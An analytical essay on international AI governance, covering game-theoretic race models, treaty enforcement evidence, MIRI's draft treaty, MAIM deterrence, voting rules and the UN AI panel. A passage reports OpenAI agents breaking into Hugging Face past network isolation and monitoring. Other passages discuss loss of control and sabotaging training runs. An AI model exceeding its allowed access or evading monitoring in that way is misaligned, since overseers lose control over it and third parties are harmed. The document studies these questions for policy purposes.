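If both race, they spend heavily and take risks without either gaining a lead, so each gets only 1. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state would still gain by breaking it.

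An agency could help by catching violators and penalizing them. If it catches a violation with probability *p*, and the penalty lowers the violator's payoff by *F*, racing alone is worth 4 − *pF* on average. Restraint is at least as good if 4 − *pF* ≤ 3, so *pF* must be at least 1. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 2, and if they catch a tenth, it must be at least 10. A state that expects its rival to race also loses 1 by restraining, so a penalty slightly above these minimums works even between states that don't trust each other at all.

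Rivals can also punish each other without an agency if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each restrains as long as the other does, but races for ever once the other has raced. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. Restraint is then worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Racing brings 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good if

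3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* ≥ 1/3.

Most governments probably give next year more than a third of the weight they give this year. On these numbers, two rivals could keep their bargain without a court or sanctions, as long as each could see what the other was doing.

### If the winner takes nearly everything

Now suppose racing alone is worth 10, because the winner gets a military or economic lead that others can't easily close. Then the expected penalty, *pF*, must be at least 7. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty itself must be at least 14, which is more than the 10 that racing is worth, and ordinary trade sanctions would hardly be enough.

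In repeated play the condition becomes 3 ≥ 10(1 − *w*) + *w*, where *w* is the weight a government gives to what happens after its rival responds to a violation. So *w* must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. A patient government could meet this, but only if its rival would notice a violation quickly. Suppose a government values each year 90% as much as the year before. If its rival takes two years to detect a violation and respond, *w* is 0.9², or 0.81, and the government still chooses restraint. If the rival takes three years, *w* falls to 0.73 and the government races. If racing alone is worth only 4 instead of 10, the government chooses restraint even when the rival takes ten years to respond.

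Even this is too optimistic if the lead becomes permanent, because the rival can no longer push the violator's payoff back down to 1. An agency would have to stop the violation before the lead became permanent, so it would need to monitor preparations such as collecting chips and be able to interrupt them.

### If even the winner is afraid

Some people think racing would end badly for everyone, for instance because the winner would lose control of its own AI. Suppose racing while the rival restrains itself is therefore worth only 2. A state now prefers to restrain itself if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races.

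If a government thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *q*, it expects a payoff of 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is at least as good when *q* is at least one half. A government that puts the probability at 40% will race, even though it would much rather nobody did. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to go after a hare.

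| Racing alone is worth | What restraint requires | What the agency mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | *pF* ≥ 1, or *w* ≥ 1/3 | Reliable inspection and moderate penalties |
| 10 | *pF* ≥ 7, or *w* ≥ 7/9 | Early warning and the power to stop a violation |
| 2 | *q* ≥ 1/2 | Inspection that each side believes |

Much of the disagreement about an AI agency is about which row is right. An agency that only publishes inspection reports could be enough if governments are afraid of winning the race, but nearly useless if they expect winning to let them rule the world. Governments may also disagree with each other about what winning is worth. If A thinks that racing alone is worth 2 and B thinks it is worth 10, B will race, and A will race too because it expects B to. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough, although penalties would then only need to deter the other.

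### What the game leaves out

A state that is ahead may expect a payoff above 1 from a race. If it expects 4 even when its rival also races, it won't sign an agreement worth 3, and penalties that apply only to members won't change that. The other states would have to offer it something more or wait until its lead shrinks.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly report a violation in one year out of 20, an agreement backed by permanent retaliation will last only 20 years on average, even if nobody cheats. States could forgive more readily, but that would weaken the penalty for cheating.

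The threat to race for ever isn't entirely believable either, because after a violation both states would be better off returning to restraint and getting 3 a year each. A punishment that benefits the injured state is easier to believe. For example, the violator might have to restrain itself for a year while the other state raced. Over the two years, the violator would get 4 + 0 instead of 3 + 3*w*, so *w* would again need to be at least 1/3. With AI, however, the injured state would benefit by doing the dangerous work that the agreement was meant to prevent.

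Finally, a government may intend to comply while one of its companies or intelligence services does not, and inspectors may not be able to distinguish this from a violation the government intended.

### With more countries

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used two models to study treaties that no outside authority can enforce. One is a repeated game in which states can renegotiate after someone cheats. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem. If one of 200 countries cheats, the other 199 would mostly hurt themselves by abandoning the treaty, so they would rather carry on. Each country knows this when it decides whether to cheat.

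A paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization likewise concludes that a self-enforcing agreement can't hold in a simple prisoner's dilemma, although countries can do a little better in more complex models.

In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett found that three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 can be few enough for others. All 200 or so will cooperate through a self-enforcing treaty only when the gains from cooperation are small. The essential bargain on AI may need only two countries, which would help, but the gains from avoiding a dangerous race would be very large. When gains are large, the other members are reluctant to give up the whole agreement to punish one member.

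Negotiations could start with only the countries that matter most. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends this for the climate, with talks among the twenty or so largest emitters. Its model predicts lower emissions even if the talks produce two or three competing treaties. When one bloc cuts its emissions, the others benefit too. Competing treaties would be much riskier for AI, because an American bloc and a Chinese bloc could each make its own members comply and still race against the other.

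### Do treaties with penalties work better?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022), the review that supporters of trade penalties cite, provides some evidence on this from real treaties. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

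Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, had more child labour afterwards. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

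In fields other than trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. In the game, a high *p* has no effect if *F* is zero.

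This is a useful warning for anyone who wants an AI agency that only monitors and reports, but the evidence has limits. Governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case they would have complied without the penalties. Some treaties may also have seemed ineffective because few people had studied them well.

The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out two-country deals such as the Soviet–American missile treaty, under which each side watched the other's factory. Such deals are the closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China. The finding on oversight also may not apply to an arms race. A government that races out of fear might well stop if it could see that its rival had stopped. But a government doesn't mistreat its prisoners because it fears that its neighbour is secretly mistreating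 more of them, so seeing the neighbour's record won't help.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups had larger effects, which fits Barrett's theory. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, probably because each member gets something from the others that it could lose.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept its members

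The best-known success outside trade is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the UN has joined. It has phased out 98% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. Trade restrictions, money and substitutes for the chemicals all helped.

Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the Protocol, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep its industry would therefore lose most of its customers, and more with every country that joined. Members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Certifying countries' AI regulation would require a very similar ban, for example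 on brakes designed with AI from an uncertified state.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' additional costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had large populations that were just starting to buy refrigerators, which used these chemicals, so the Protocol might have failed without them.

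Companies were meanwhile developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, had long opposed regulation, but in 1988 it promised to stop making them and could expect to sell the replacements. American officials also estimated that preventing skin cancer among Americans would make cutting CFCs worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same, so the country did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

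A hospital could use a narrow medical model instead of a more general one, much as a factory could use another coolant. But nothing except advanced AI offers a lead over a rival in every field at once, and governments would find that lead hardest to give up. An AI agreement could therefore copy the Protocol's trade rules and its fund and still be much harder to keep.

Cheating was also easier to detect than it would be with AI, because CFCs drift across borders and a training run leaves no such trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, banned worldwide since 2010, had risen for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, without the scientists needing permission to inspect Chinese factories. Emissions then fell again.

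### What could members get?

An agency can also penalize cheating by withdrawing benefits reserved for members. Suppose that each year mutual restraint is worth 3 to a member, racing alone is worth 4, and the agency gives each member that restrains a benefit worth 2. If the agency catches half of the cheats and withdraws their benefit, the expected loss from cheating is 1, just enough to offset the gain. If racing alone is worth 10, the gain is 7 and the benefit has to be worth 14, more than four times as much as mutual restraint.

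A benefit can discourage cheating only if the agency can take it back. Model weights are a poor choice, because a country that leaves can keep its copy. Access to a model over the internet is better, since the provider can switch it off. Chips fall in between. They last only a few years, so a country that stops receiving new ones will fall behind, but it could first use its old ones to rush to develop advanced AI. Chipmaking machines are more dangerous to share than chips, because a country could keep using them for many years after it left.

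Joining could give most countries chips, cheap access to good models, a share of the profits, and help against attacks by criminals who use AI. These benefits would be less persuasive to the United States and China, which would supply most of them. Those two could gain mainly each other's restraint, and perhaps help keeping everyone else from catching up.

### A coalition against superintelligence

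A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, combines nearly all of these incentives. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

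The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit several developers had already exceeded by 2025, and smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from inspectors. People could keep using existing models. Members would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable, because better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on compute. Within 120 days, they would have to declare and place under monitoring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

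Members could own such groups of chips, but any other state that did so should expect members to act against it. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, and sales to anyone else normally refused. Members would need the consent of both leading countries to sell each other chipmaking machines, in case the buyer planned to leave later. These two countries could also limit the world's yearly chip production so that nobody could stockpile chips for a breakout.

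The coalition treats outsiders more harshly than a certification scheme does. Countries outside a certification scheme lose trade but may build what they like, whereas the coalition bans even outsiders from building superintelligence and allows members to stop them by force. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because a pause by only a few countries would not delay superintelligence for long. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would catch up in perhaps two years if only the United States and China paused.

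### Leaving with or without the chips

A member could leave the coalition after giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the chemical weapons ban and three months under the NPT. North Korea withdrew from the NPT while developing nuclear weapons. Britain's exit from the EU took much longer, but it didn't raise fears that Britain would then build something dangerous.

A notice period alone would achieve little, because a government that expelled the inspectors on the first day could use the rest of the year to train models. With a million H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. The same run would take about four years with 10,000 chips.

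The draft therefore requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment before it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. A state determined to race would presumably refuse, but its refusal would at least be an early and unmistakable warning. Scher and colleagues also suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips.

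They considered a stricter version in which members would destroy existing AI chips and close the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give the others much longer to respond. They rejected this version because people would lose the benefits of AI that is already in use. But a treaty that leaves its members more useful computing also leaves them less warning if one of them decides to race to build advanced AI.

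### Force as the last penalty

If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking member would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

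This is meant to make *F* very large, and it might deter a small country. But using it against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. A promise not to retaliate might not hold once the first missiles had landed. If one of these two leading countries attacked the other, they would also be unlikely to agree on whether the attack was justified.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the danger from advanced AI would hold a coalition of states together. Its paper *The Coalition* (2025) gives examples of enemies that joined forces against a greater threat, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war, so countries can accept enormous costs when frightened enough.

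But these alliances mostly formed after the enemy had attacked. Britain and France failed to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, and Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead. Stalin became Britain's ally only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years later. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes, there may be no chance to form a coalition after the first attack. MIRI accepts that people could object that the threat is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer. The harder problem may be that the threat isn't external, because a government may think it can win the race to build superintelligence.

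The draft has other drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues admit. People would go without useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a race carries a greater risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, as they note many experts do, may find the draft worthwhile, but someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see it as a ban on useful science enforced by threats of war.

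### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states can restrain each other without an agreement like this. They expect that a country's rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive lead, and that this threat would deter every government from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

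The sabotage would begin with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting the training data. If that failed, rivals could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the worst case bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider building underground an impractical defence, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

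In the game, sabotage makes racing less attractive. Suppose it succeeds with probability *s* and leaves the racer with nothing. If racing alone is worth 10 without sabotage, the racer now expects 10(1 − *s*), so restraint, which is worth 3, is at least as good when *s* is at least 0.7. If racing alone is worth 4, *s* only needs to be 0.25. The larger the prize, the more reliable rivals' sabotage must be to make restraint the better choice.

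MAIM's great advantage is that states don't have to join anything. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the abilities that a pause would forbid, and that countries will break treaties that lack verification and the threat of force. MIRI's draft, published eight months later, has both, but the objection about armed forces still applies to it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could escalate into a war and would probably slow AI down without permanently stopping it. The paper adds that if developers learned to protect their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

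MIRI objects that some powerful people want superintelligence so badly that threats won't deter them. Secret sabotage may not deter a government either, because if it thinks it has only had bad luck, it will try again. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, count it as an advantage that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but developers improve their models all the time, and a rival would have to decide at what point an ordinary project had become a bid for domination. It could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, or wait until it was too late to stop the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on how they would escalate, to put data centres far from cities, and to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which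 means deterrence would need many of the same inspectors as a treaty.

Both plans therefore depend on inspection and ultimately on force, but recent experience suggests that force can undermine inspection. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for action against a dangerous AI project. But after the attacks, inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

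## Who would decide, how fast, and who would check the agency?

Before an agency could order sanctions or let its members attack a data centre, someone would have to decide that a state had broken the rules. Who could make that decision would depend on the agency's voting system. Governments would also want to know whether the agency could act fast enough to keep up with the technology, and what they could do if it acted badly.

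### What a veto costs

Under unanimity, one member can stop anything. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, whatever the others do. Among 27 members, as in the European Union, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. Among 193, as in the United Nations, it is 0.95¹⁹³, or about 0.005%, so roughly one proposal in 20,000 would pass. Other rules do better on the same assumption:

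| A proposal passes if | 27 members | 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| nobody objects | 25% | 0.005% |
| at most one member objects | 61% | 0.06% |
| two-thirds agree, including five members with a veto | 77% | 77% |
| two-thirds agree | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A former official of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, writes in IPS Journal that its anti-bribery body already approves reports on each country even if one member objects, so a government can't block its own report alone.

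Real governments don't object independently, however. At the UN, for example, 134 developing countries negotiate as a bloc. If all members belonged to five blocs, each voting as one, the chance of a unanimous decision would be 77% rather than 0.005%. Diplomats also rewrite a text until the likely objectors can accept it. But some governments object on principle, and a single government that always objects reduces the chance to zero. Others may hold up a proposal they like in order to get something else.

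Unanimity often produces agreements with little substance. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI without a vote, so none of the 193 members blocked it. But they couldn't agree on detailed principles for running it and settled for a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

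A veto for a few great powers looks much better in the table than it would be in an AI agency. The governments most likely to get a veto are those with frontier developers, and they would object to rules binding those developers far more than 5% of the time. If the United States and China each objected 40% of the time, only 36% of proposals would get past both.

Vetoes are also hard to take back. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one that would end its veto. In August 2025 Japan, also speaking for Brazil, Germany and India, complained that another year of talks on reforming the Council had produced nothing substantial, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. If an agency gave vetoes to today's AI leaders, they would probably still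 hold them after others had taken the lead.

Majority voting avoids this, but the result can depend on whether the majority is counted from all members or only those voting. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 countries didn't vote. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, the appointments would have needed 129 votes and failed, even though only the United States and Paraguay voted against them.

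That vote also did not require the losing side to do anything. A vote to stop a training run would, and a state that lost it might ignore the order.

### Who has a stake?

Another option is to give more votes to the states with more at stake, as the satellite network Intelsat did according to use. In AI, the obvious measure is compute. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) puts the United States at 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China at 15%. The votes would then look like this:

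| | United States | China | The other 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Votes by compute | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Half by each method | 38% | 8% | 54% |

If countries had votes in proportion to their computing power, the United States could pass anything by itself, even under a two-thirds rule. At a threshold of 80%, it would also need China's votes or half of the remaining votes. The other countries could never pass anything against it, even if they all voted together. This arrangement would hardly differ from American regulation.

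If the two methods were mixed, the United States could block any decision alone under a two-thirds rule, because the other members would have only 62% of the votes between them. China, with 8%, could not. It would be unlikely to join on those terms, so the founders might have to require its consent separately, which would bring back the great-power veto. The EU's qualified majority, which counts both states and people, works partly because no member is nearly as dominant as the United States would be here.

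Voting weights also go out of date. Members of the International Monetary Fund agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. Shares of AI computing could change a great deal in much less time.

Compute measures a country's stake as a producer of AI, which leaves out most of the people an accident could hurt. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite a count of more than 150 countries without AI computing centres. A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI would still reach those countries.

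The agency could use different voting rules for different questions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a legal scholar's case for a world AI organisation, suggests subsidiary bodies, each with its own protocol and suitable voting rules. Countries paying for a shared computing centre could then vote on its budget in proportion to their contributions, while every member had an equal vote on safety standards. States would still disagree about which body should handle a question.

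### Treaties take years

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In its January 2026 table, this length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later cut some recent values by up to 20%. In spring 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

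The UN panel reports a doubling every four to seven months for this kind of task. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time at 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The table compares these rates with the speed of some international procedures.

| Procedure | Time | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
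| Convention on reporting nuclear accidents, from the Chernobyl disaster to entry into force (1986) | 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Addition of the Novichok nerve agents to the chemical weapons ban, from proposal to effect (2018–2020) | 20 months | 7 times | 32 times |
| UN panel on AI, from the decision to create it to its first report (2024–2026) | 21 months | 8 times | 38 times |
| IAEA, from President Eisenhower's proposal to entry into force of its statute (1953–1957) | 44 months | about 80 times | about 2,000 times |

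The last row is not a firm forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, and a system that succeeds at software tasks is not necessarily dangerous. Even so, a treaty full of technical limits would probably be out of date by the time it took effect.

Governments can act quickly when frightened. The IPS Journal article cites the International Energy Agency, which rich countries set up after the 1973 oil shock, and the FATF. But the FATF began without a treaty, and the convention adopted after Chernobyl only required governments to tell each other about nuclear accidents. Neither required anyone to give up a weapon or a profitable industry.

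The usual answer is to put the principles in a treaty and the technical details in annexes. The Völkerrechtsblog proposal starts with a framework convention, and states add protocols as they agree on more. Camelli and de Mooij want one framework with six annexes, including one on evaluating frontier models. Both proposals would still require governments to negotiate additions, so they would save less time than letting a technical board change an annex.

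In a faster version, the treaty might require members to license any training run above a threshold set in an annex. A board of engineers would propose a new threshold, and governments would have 60 days to object. Unless a third of them did, the new threshold would bind every member six months later, without another round of ratification. Governments that did nothing would let the change through, whereas in ordinary treaty-making their inaction would block it.

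The Montreal Protocol has a similar procedure. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers, and the decision normally binds all of them, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

AI would make that line harder to draw. Cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would change only one number but could extend the rules to many universities and smaller firms. The treaty could let the board cut the threshold by at most a factor of three a year, roughly the rate of efficiency improvement assumed in the earlier example, and leave larger changes to the member states. In an emergency, the board could be allowed to go further, but its order would lapse after 90 days unless governments confirmed it.

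The treaty could also have sanctions take effect unless most members voted them down, so that delay would no longer help the violator. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule. It adopts a ruling unless every member, including the winner, rejects it, whereas under the trade rules before 1995 a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. But sanctions would then depend on the people who found the violation, and governments would have much more reason to pressure them.

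### Keeping facts apart from decisions

The climate panel, the IPCC, is the best-known attempt to protect experts from this kind of pressure. Governments help choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. A minister can't easily dismiss a summary that their own government approved line by line. However, a full cycle takes six or seven years, and six years is long enough for 18 doublings at the faster rate above. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

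The UN's AI panel has less of that government backing so that it can work faster. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, plus shorter briefs when the panel sees fit. The 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel may not cover military AI.

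The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings for up to two days a year. The Dialogue doesn't negotiate treaties, but its chairs write a summary. The second Dialogue's chairs will also consult governments about shared priorities. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue got new money from the UN's regular budget, so both rely on existing staff and voluntary contributions. Companies may contribute as long as the amounts are public.

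Even this modest arrangement took a while to set up. Governments decided on it in September 2024, and the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of the draft resolution between 1 April and 12 May 2025 alone. Once appointed, the experts worked quickly, finishing their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They published it on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Dialogue in Geneva.

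The report warns that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act on a danger by the time governments have good evidence of it. The panel counted more than 40 types of tools for governing AI and found that few users measured whether the tools worked. It acknowledged other gaps in knowledge, such as how much AI helps people trying to make biological weapons. An agency would have to set limits without waiting for these questions to be answered.

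In September the panel published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The panel found that several layers of safeguards had failed at once, including network isolation and monitoring, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, very fast by the IPCC's standards.

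The panel could move so fast partly because others had done the investigating. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* quotes the brief's figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, which match those METR had published in August. The panel is mandated to analyse existing research and has no right to demand a company's records. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the panel would have had little to write about. An agency that wanted independent fact-finders would have to give them access as well as job security.

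Critics doubt that the panel is as independent as its mandate suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations says that four of the 40 experts work mainly for big American technology companies. It adds that the short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and that the founding resolution didn't say who would write the panel's procedures. Before the experts started work, Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Ukraine abstained from the vote on their appointment, objecting that Russia's nominee helped to run a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

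The Dialogue has been less well received. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, complained that governments in Geneva agreed on the need to govern AI but not on the purpose of governing it. That's a fair description of the meeting, which lasted two days and had no power to make decisions. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews its digital agreements in its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027.

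### The case against a strong agency

An agency that could close a data centre or cut a country off from chips might do a lot of damage, unlike a panel that only writes reports, and some people who want AI regulated would rather not create such an agency.

Companies might capture the agency. They have most of the expertise, and the agency would need some information about their models that only they could provide. Membership can favour them too. Stokel-Walker reports that days after the first Dialogue, the UN launched a commission on AI whose members included executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no one from civil society. The commission is meant to widen access to AI rather than regulate it, so the imbalance matters less than it would in an agency.

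Great powers might capture the agency. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. It accused him of mismanagement, while he said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation. The United States paid over a fifth of the budget and threatened to stop. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful a year later, after someone else had taken the job. An inspector at an AI agency who remembered this might hesitate to report findings that the American or Chinese government would dislike.

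The most serious objection is that nobody could escape a bad decision. A developer that dislikes California's rules can move to Texas, and voters can compare the results in the two states. If a single world regulator banned a safe and useful kind of AI, patients everywhere would go without the medicines it might have found, and no country would be using it to show what the others were missing. An agency that controlled the most advanced systems could also become very hard to remove.

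Allowing members to leave would reduce this danger but increase the risk of breakout. Most safeguards are therefore meant to limit what the agency can do to its members.

The simplest safeguard is a narrow mandate. An agency that could set and check limits on the most dangerous training runs, but had no say over copyright, jobs or what chatbots may say about politics, would have less power to abuse. But people keep finding new uses for AI, and each new harm will give someone a reason to widen the mandate. Unanimity would be useful here, because an extension that every member had to ratify would be hard to pass.

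Courts can help if the people affected are allowed to use them. In 2001 the UN Security Council listed a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, as a supporter of terrorists, and governments froze his assets. He couldn't see the evidence or appeal to an independent judge at the UN. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European regulation that applied the freeze to him, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. A developer facing an order from an AI agency would need a proper appeal from the start. The court would also have to rule quickly, and in urgent cases the order would probably have to stay in force until it did.

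Audits are easier to arrange. The UN already has a Joint Inspection Unit, whose members serve five-year terms and can investigate any part of the UN system, though they can only recommend changes. Auditors of an AI agency would have to check whether it had leaked secrets or treated similar companies differently, so they would need almost as much access as the agency's own inspectors.

Representing countries without frontier developers would make it harder for the leaders in AI to capture the agency, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agency put safety first. In submissions for the first Dialogue, governments were the only group whose top priority was help with building AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most states might reasonably prefer an agency that spread AI to one that slowed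 it down.

The Völkerrechtsblog proposal would also add an advisory council in which states, developers and affected communities had an equal voice. This seems harmless if the council only gives advice. But if the three groups voted on binding rules, developers would hold a third of the votes, and no measure that needed more than two-thirds could pass without some of them. It is also unclear whom governments would send. The IPS Journal article points out that central bankers and bank supervisors can work together because they have similar jobs at home, whereas few countries have an AI ministry and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies.

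Finally, the treaty could make the agency expire unless members renewed it. A sunset clause gives small states a date at which the others have to listen to them, but its effect depends on the vote required. If renewal needed unanimity, any member could end the agency by not voting. If the agency continued unless a majority ended it, it might last forever. Members could instead let its emergency powers expire every few years unless two-thirds voted to renew them. Inspections would continue by default, so a state hoping to cheat couldn't end them just by waiting.

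## Would the United States, China and the AI companies accept it?

A narrow mandate and an expiry date could make an agency easier to join. By late 2026, the leaders of nearly 30 countries had asked UN members to explore creating one, but the leaders of the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, had not.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb's office published. The signatories made three requests:

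- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, test models before releasing them, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and help countries in every region get the expertise to evaluate AI.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

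Under the third request, the agency could not punish anyone. When a model crossed a threshold, it would call a meeting where governments would decide what to do, so they would give up very little sovereignty. The signatories also addressed their demand for "mandatory" testing to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory. The Call binds nobody and doesn't say where the thresholds should be, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

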